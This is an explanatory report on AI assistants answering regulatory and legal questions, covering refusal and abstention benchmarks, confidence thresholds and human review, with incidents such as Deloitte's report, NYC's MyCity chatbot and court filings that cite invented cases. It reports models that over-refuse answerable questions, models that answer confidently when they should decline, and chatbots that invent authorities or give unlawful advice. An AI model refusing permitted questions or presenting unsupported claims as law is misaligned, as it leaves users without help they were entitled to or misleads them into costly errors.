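Training can change this behaviour. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models, which score another model's replies during its training. In a general test, untrained reward models were barely better than chance at preferring the reply that fitted the retrieved passages. The researchers then trained some on legal questions with the supporting passage removed, so that the preferred reply was to decline. Training mainly on criminal law from the Australian state of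 Victoria also raised accuracy on US housing statutes, by 16.2 percentage points in one case.

### Refusing too often and too rarely

The largest of these tests covers drug regulation. For *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to write 17,223 questions about 700 drug labels. Of these, 3,935 have no answer in the label. The researchers made them by putting a medical term into a standard question and using software to confirm that the term isn't in the label. One question is how to monitor BNP, a substance doctors measure in blood, in patients taking a drug called New Day.

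Each model received the whole label. Xiong and colleagues scored refusals by F1, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were right) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused).

| Model | Refusal F1 | Right answers to factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.796 | 50.0% |
| Llama-70B | 0.789 | 52.6% |
| Qwen-32B | 0.756 | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.748 | 52.6% |
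| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.731 | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.725 | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.717 | 50.7% |
| Mistral-14B | 0.710 | 50.3% |
| Qwen-14B | 0.709 | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 54.1% |

The smallest model had the best refusal score and the worst accuracy. The leading commercial models refused about 99% of the unanswerable questions, but they also refused many that the label answers. For GPT-5.2, a recall of 99% and an F1 of 0.701 imply a precision of about 54%, so nearly half of its refusals were mistakes. If the test used every question in the benchmark, GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the answerable ones. It may have made some of these mistakes because it failed to find the relevant passage in a long document. Its accuracy on factual questions rose to 81.7% when it received only the right passage.

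These unanswerable questions are also easy to recognise because each contains a term that the label lacks, but the question about the gym's HIPAA deadline has no such clue.

Models can also answer when they should decline. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), Claude models filled in a national heart-procedure registry from patients' records, with an instruction to decline when unsure. They declined 43 of 4,214 times, or 1%. On questions about when events happened, such as a patient's arrival or discharge, their accuracy was 62%, but they declined only 4.9% of the time. Trained staff agreed with each other on about 98% of all the questions, so ambiguity alone is unlikely to explain the errors.

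A buyer can't assume that a model errs in only one direction, so a test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, with a separate count of mistakes on each.

### Setting a threshold for declining

A more controllable approach is to give every answer a confidence score and have software withhold the answers that score below a threshold. The score might come from the model's stated confidence, the agreement between repeated answers, a support checker, or a combination. A developer sets the threshold in four steps:

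1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in building the system.
2. Run the system on them and record each answer's score.
3. For each possible threshold, count the answers that would go out, the wrong ones among them, and the right ones that the system would withhold.
4. Choose a threshold, then check it on a further set of questions.

The figures below are invented, for 200 HIPAA questions. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers.

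| Threshold | Answers given | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Error rate of answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100% | 30 | 15% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 160 | 80% | 16 | 10% | 26 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 60% | 6 | 5% | 56 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 40% | 2 | 2.5% | 92 |

The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If it does k times as much harm as withholding a right one, the total cost is

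k × wrong answers given + right answers withheld.

At k = 1, the system should answer everything, for a loss of 30. At k = 5, a threshold of 0.8 gives the lowest loss, 86, and at k = 10, a threshold of 0.9 gives the lowest, 112. k plays the same role as the penalty that Kalai and colleagues attach to a wrong answer, except that software enforces it and the model does not have to respond to it.

*Commit or Abstain?* applies this kind of weighting to legal citations. In each of 5,314 questions, a model had to pick the holding (the point a court decided) for which a later court had cited a case. In 1,670 of them, the right holding was missing, so the correct choice was "none". Six ordinary language models picked a holding anyway in 38–86% of those cases. The best of the six, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of all the questions set aside for testing. Accepting its answer only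 when a second, much cheaper model agreed cut this to 9.4%, but raised the share of questions needlessly sent to a person from 3.0% to 12.7%. By the formula above, the second model is worth using if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review, which it surely is in legal work.

This works only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A calibrated score also matches the actual rate of right answers, so that 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 are right. A model's stated confidence may have neither property. In Alrajeh's test, stated confidence averaged 0.95 for correct answers and 0.91 for invented citations, and a threshold of 0.8 would have let through 91% of the invented citations. Joren and colleagues combined stated confidence with the judgment of whether the passages were sufficient, which raised the share of given answers that were right by up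 to 10% for some models.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Choosing a threshold from past questions does not by itself promise anything about new ones. Conformal methods add a small safety margin that turns the choice into a statistical guarantee. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) uses them to cap the expected rate of hallucinated answers while declining as seldom as possible. In a simple version, the developer takes the lowest threshold for which

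(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration questions, W is the number of them that get a wrong answer, and α is the highest acceptable rate. With 200 questions and α = 5%, W can be at most 9. In the table above, the threshold of 0.8 passes with 6 wrong answers and 0.6 fails with 16. The expected share of new questions that get a wrong answer is then at most 5%.

The 5% guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers 60% of them, up to 8.3% of the answers that users see could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average, so many easy questions about definitions can offset a high error rate on deadlines. A guarantee can also be sound but too low to be useful. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers guarantees on both how often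 a model answers and how often it is right, but reports 75% correctness among the answers given, which would not satisfy a compliance officer.

This guarantee, like the one for support checkers, assumes exchangeability, which means that new questions and their right answers must come from the same mix as the calibration set. A change in the law breaks this assumption. Suppose 8% of users' questions concern the deadline for giving patients their records, and the system has been answering "30 days" correctly and with high confidence. Once clinics must meet the 15-day deadline, all of those answers are wrong. The share of questions answered wrongly rises from 3% to 11%, but the confidence scores stay the same because nothing inside the system has changed.

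Changes to the system can break the assumption too. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), accuracy could fall below the promised level when the calibration claims came from a different model. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports a similar problem after changes to a model's settings, such as how much randomness it uses. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, warn that whether the assumption holds depends on the retriever. A developer therefore has to update the calibration answers and set the threshold again after each relevant amendment and each change of model, settings or search. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that recalibration does not help if the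 search misses the governing provision.

### The case against too much refusal

If the assistant declines to answer a clinic manager's question about a stolen laptop, she still has a deadline to meet. She may search the web and find a page that describes the proposed Security Rule as law. None of these studies followed users after a refusal, so the size of the harm from refusals is unknown, but a developer who counts only wrong answers will miss it.

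Many refusals are also unnecessary. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals when it had already retrieved the answer. Training a model to decline can make this worse. In the Minecraft test, a small model trained that way declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before training, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

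Professional users may get more unnecessary refusals than other users. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found that four small models refused more harmless questions on sensitive topics when the user first gave a professional reason for asking. Those refusals came from safety training, not missing evidence, and questions about breach deadlines are much less likely to trigger them. Still, an institution that runs a small model on its own computers should test it with questions worded as its staff would ask them.

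Developers often compromise by having the assistant answer everything and add a caveat such as "This may be inaccurate. Please consult a lawyer." If an answer has 20 claims and one is doubtful, this caveat casts equal doubt on all 20. If it also appears under every answer, readers can't use it to judge which answers are less reliable.

### Partial answers

A better compromise is to give what the sources support and say exactly what is missing. For the stolen laptop, an assistant with only federal law in its collection might write:

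> Unless the data was encrypted to the standards in HHS guidance, HIPAA generally requires you to notify each affected patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach (45 CFR 164.404). The police can ask you to wait (164.412). Was the laptop encrypted, and how many patients' records were on it? The number affects when you must notify HHS and whether you must notify the media. I have not checked your state's breach law, which may set a shorter deadline, because my collection contains only federal law.

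In this reply, the assistant answers, asks and declines at once, so the manager knows what to look up next. Developers can train models to do part of this. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model that learned to explain what is missing when it declines, for example by naming the facts a question leaves out.

Withholding a whole answer because some of its claims are bad can discard many sound ones. In the original tests by Das and colleagues, GPT-5 with BM25 gave 30 faulty GDPR answers. At the system's average length, those answers contained about 540 claims, of which 51 were bad. A perfect detector that could only withhold whole answers would have withheld all 30, losing roughly 490 sound claims.

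A partial answer differs from what *MARO* (2026) calls partial abstention, in which a reply declines and then answers anyway. For example, "I can't confirm the deadline, but it is probably 30 days" still gives the user an unsupported number. A test that sorts replies only into answers and refusals cannot distinguish the two. Franzone and colleagues' labels have no category for a partial answer, so training on them could discourage useful partial answers along with harmful partial abstention.

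Marking a doubtful claim is usually safer than deleting it. If software removes "unless the data was encrypted" because its support score is low, the rest of the sentence becomes false for every clinic that encrypted its laptops. But a partial answer works only if the remaining claims don't depend on the doubtful one. If it is unclear whether HIPAA covers the organisation, the assistant should resolve that before discussing deadlines, because every deadline depends on it. If the deadline itself is doubtful, the assistant should leave the number out, because a manager may copy it into her calendar without the warning.

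## Human review and what happens without it

A partial answer helps a clinic manager only if someone checks it before she acts on it. In several well-documented incidents, nobody checked properly, and outsiders later found the errors.

### Deloitte's report on welfare compliance

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check a welfare compliance system against the law and government policy. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages. According to emails and letters the department released, the report also cited a 2012 journal article that appears to be invented and gave a real article the wrong title. Paoli (2025) adds that the report contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

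Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later published. After finishing the analysis, the team used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The team was trained to check AI output against source material, and Deloitte says a review of the output "corrected some errors" but not all. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It is unclear from the two letters whether a proper review failed or never took place.

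An academic who studies welfare noticed the errors and told a journalist, who contacted the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the report's date. Crawford confirmed that she had not written the books. The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. It also objected that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations without telling the department that AI was the cause. Deloitte issued a corrected version in September and said the findings and recommendations had not changed. *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025), the report's web page, records another round of corrections in February 2026.

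Using AI to format citations seems harmless, which may be why the errors got through. The team had given the AI tool its complete list of sources. If that list was accurate, comparing it with the finished footnotes would have exposed the invented works.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that the chatbot told them employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law prohibits. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with government rent vouchers. Wilkins describes in *Fight City Hall* how the chatbot gave some background about tips and then drew a false conclusion from it.

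No one reviewed the chatbot's answers before business owners saw them, so the city was relying on users to catch mistakes. After the first report, the city made this explicit in a new notice, quoted by THE CITY (2024). The notice told users to "always double-check" the answers through the links provided and not to treat them as legal advice, but a shop owner who could reliably check the answers would have had little need for the chatbot.

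The city also improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. But it left the chatbot online for almost two more years. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" while looking for budget savings, and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. No public count exists of how many businesses followed its advice.

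### Court filings with invented authorities

The best-known court case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that do not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

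Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has collected cases like this since 2025. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. He makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that a judge chose not to mention. It covers the United States best because court records are easier to obtain there.

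Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases as of November 2026. Charlotin, the researcher, logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better AI tools, and does not think there are many cases "all things considered".

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and late November, but the quarterly figures add up to only about 700 over that period. If those figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin must also have been adding older cases, and the latest quarters will probably rise as he finds more. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on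 real decisions that a court had since set aside.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. In England, a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. According to the Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the precedent is understood to have come from an AI answer generated during an internet search. A person can therefore rely on AI output without choosing to use an AI assistant.

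### A drug maker that did not know a rule existed

No well-known HIPAA case of this kind seems to exist. The closest example in health regulation is *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. FDA inspectors found in October 2025 that it had sold drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. The owner replied that she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent "never told" her.

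The agent left out a rule, and the owner had no independent list of her duties that would have revealed the omission. Nothing in the letter suggests that the agent invented a rule. The inspectors found many other violations, including insects and filth in the building, so better AI output alone would not have made the company compliant. The company had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA sent the letter.

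### What an effective review consists of

Suppose a patient asks a clinic for her records in December 2026, and an assistant tells the manager, "You must provide them within 15 days (45 CFR 164.524)." An effective review has four steps:

1. **Open the cited provision.** Section 164.524 gives the clinic 30 days.
2. **Check the legal status and date.** The 15-day deadline is not yet in force, so the assistant has given it the wrong legal status.
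3. **Look for an exception or a missing duty.** The section allows one extension of up to 30 days if the clinic gives the patient its reasons in writing. State law may set a shorter deadline.
4. **Compare the rule with the facts.** The reviewer confirms when the request arrived, because the deadline runs from that date.

The third step takes the most skill. A reviewer who only follows the citations in an answer will miss any duty the answer omits. It helps to list the duties from the regulation before reading the AI's answer. For the drug maker, a list of the main sections of the manufacturing rules would have included process validation.

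Corrections need the same review as the original. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which lawyers responded to a complaint about fabricated quotations by removing the quotation marks and keeping the false descriptions of the cases. *ai hallucinations* (Masnick) reports on a corrected brief that contained further fake cases. A reviewer who finds one invented citation should check the whole document again, because the same process produced the rest of it.

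### How well people catch errors

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could have found the mistake themselves. This is known as automation bias, and there is little direct evidence of how strongly it affects compliance officers. Das, Ju, Qian and their colleagues measured the accuracy of AI systems but not that of the people who rely on them.

Even careful readers differ on what a source supports. Qian and colleagues' two law-trained annotators disagreed about 17 of 148 claims, or 11%. People also miss provisions, and Afane and colleagues' system found many that government lawyers had overlooked.

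Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students used AI drafts to revise their own clinical notes. The students generally maintained the quality of their notes, even though the drafts often omitted important details such as how long a symptom had lasted. Having already written their own notes may have made the omissions easier to see, whereas a clinic manager who starts from the AI's answer has nothing to compare it with.

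Citations help a reviewer who opens them but may falsely reassure one who doesn't, since a real provision often doesn't support the claim attached to it. Confidence marks can mislead in a similar way, because Alrajeh found that models can be nearly as confident about invented citations as about correct ones. Qian and colleagues' audit gave more useful warnings but passed some weak claims, which a reader would miss if they took the absence of a warning as approval. Neither study tested whether marks change which errors readers catch.

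An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors in some answers and counting how many they find. It should include missing exceptions and outdated deadlines as well as fake section numbers, and remove the planted errors before anyone acts on the answers. Comparing how many errors reviewers find with and without confidence marks would show whether the marks help. A small test can mislead, because a reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

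### Sending only doubtful items to people

Reviewing everything is slow, so some systems send people only the items that an automatic check finds doubtful. Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe one that turns companies' guideline documents into rules and then into instructions for staff who label data. It works in three steps:

1. Software checks that each extracted rule has the necessary fields in the correct format.
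2. A language model scores the rule from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including clarity and whether it covers all conditions and edge cases.
3. The lowest score decides what happens. If every score is 4 or 5, the system approves the rule. A 2 or 3 sends it to a person, and a 1 rejects it.

SAGE judges each rule by its lowest score so that high scores elsewhere don't hide a serious fault. A rule with four 5s and a 2 for completeness averages 4.4, which would look like a pass, but under SAGE a person reviews it because of the 2. A person also reviews every rule that the system inferred rather than found in the document.

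SAGE extracted 3,896 rules from 115 documents, approved 71.4% automatically, sent 28.6% to people and rejected none. To test the automatic judge, experts labelled 300 rules without seeing its decisions. They agreed with 94.1% of its approvals (precision), and it approved 97.4% of the rules they considered good (recall).

Those figures make the judge look safer than it is. Combined with the published agreement rate of 93.33%, they imply that the experts considered about 70 of the 300 rules unacceptable and that the judge approved about 14 of those. Without human review, roughly one in five unacceptable rules would have passed. If the sample is representative, an expert would have rejected about 160 of the 2,698 approved rules that remained after deduplication. Buyers should ask what share of bad items a judge catches, because precision alone does not show this.

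Sedigin and colleagues also report that 3.2% of the extracted rules were hallucinated, compared with 15.7% for a simpler system that did everything in one pass. They counted a rule as hallucinated if its meaning was too far from that of every sentence in the source. That measure could easily miss a rule that changes "60 days" to "30 days". The two systems also differ throughout the process, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human review.

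People spent 23–31 minutes on review for one complex document, while managers estimated that the whole job would take 1,423 minutes by hand. People had more than the 28.6% to review, because the system also sent them 42.8% of the finished documents. SAGE was built for company guidelines, and its developers list regulation as future work. A developer adapting it for HIPAA would need experts to label HIPAA rules, including rules without an exception.

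SAGE also uses a reviewer's approval without edits as evidence for adjusting the automatic judge. This could make the judge worse if reviewers are tired or rushed, because a careless approval is recorded the same way as a careful one. Planting errors in some answers would help to show which reviewers are reading carefully.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

In its warning letter, the FDA told the company that if it resumes production and uses AI for its manufacturing procedures, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation. The letter addresses one company, but the FDA based the demand on existing law, including 21 CFR 211.22, the regulation on quality control units, so other drug makers should expect the same treatment. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) connects the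 letter to non-binding draft FDA guidance under which companies should validate an AI tool for its intended use and keep records of the validation.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that one US state has changed its court rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The second condition matters more as fake cases become rarer. Free Law Project, the non-profit that Hicks writes for, offers a free tool that can confirm a case exists, but she stresses that only a careful reading will show whether the case supports the point it is cited for.

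Bar associations give similar advice in stronger terms. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, tells lawyers to treat AI text as a draft by a clerk on their first day and to check every line, citation and argument. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* discusses an appeal in which a lawyer filed 23 fake citations and told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court was not persuaded and imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fakes. A court judges the filing as a whole, so a 10% error rate that may sound tolerable for a research tool can still lead to sanctions.

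*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of an error sets a baseline for the penalty, while delay, concealment and blaming others after the error is found often affect how severe the penalty becomes. A clinic that discovers it has followed an invented rule should therefore correct its practice and keep a record of what happened, though court sanctions are only a loose guide to how a health regulator would react.

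### What review costs and how much is enough

The FDA has had the same problem with its own AI assistant, Elsa. Employees told CNN in July 2025 that it invented studies. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* quotes one of them as saying, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Another, quoted by Futurism, reported wasting "a lot of extra time" because they had to be vigilant when using Elsa. Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reports that some staff found Elsa useful for meeting notes and summaries. These are easier to check if the reader was at the meeting or knows the document.

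Checking a regulatory answer with 20 claims takes an hour at three minutes per claim. If an experienced officer could have researched the question in an hour, the assistant has saved no time, except perhaps on the writing. Looking for missing exceptions adds more time, because the reviewer has to read the rule, which is most of the research. An assistant is therefore likely to save more time for someone who doesn't know where to start than for someone who knows the regulation well, but the newcomer is less able to notice what the answer leaves out.

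Skipping the review can leave other people to deal with the consequences. A New York judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) warned that false citations waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. A patient is also affected if a clinic relies on a wrong deadline and tells her too late about a breach.

One way to decide whether a check is worthwhile is to compare its cost with the harm it is likely to prevent. A check pays for itself if

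p × c × L > t × w,

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, c is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss the error would cause, t is the time the check takes and w is the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose a claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and five minutes of a reviewer's time costs $10. The check is worthwhile if an error would cost more than $625. For an error that would lead to a $50,000 penalty, it saves $800 on average.

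These figures are invented, and an organisation will rarely know p or c accurately. Some harms also resist pricing, such as a patient's distress at learning late that a thief has her records. The formula is still useful because it directs attention to the consequences of an error instead of to how confident the answer sounds. A simple policy could use three levels:

| What the user will do with the answer | Suitable review |
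|---|---|
| Find the right part of the law before reading it | Open the main provision |
| Write training material or an internal policy | Open every cited provision and check its status and date |
| Notify patients, file a document, or decide that no duty applies | Have a qualified person also look for exceptions and missing duties, compare the rule with the facts, and sign the result |

A decision that no duty applies belongs in the strictest group because later work is unlikely to expose a mistake. If an assistant wrongly tells a clinic to notify its patients, someone will probably open section 164.404 while preparing the letters and may notice the error. If it wrongly says the clinic does not have to notify anyone, no one has a reason to open the section again.
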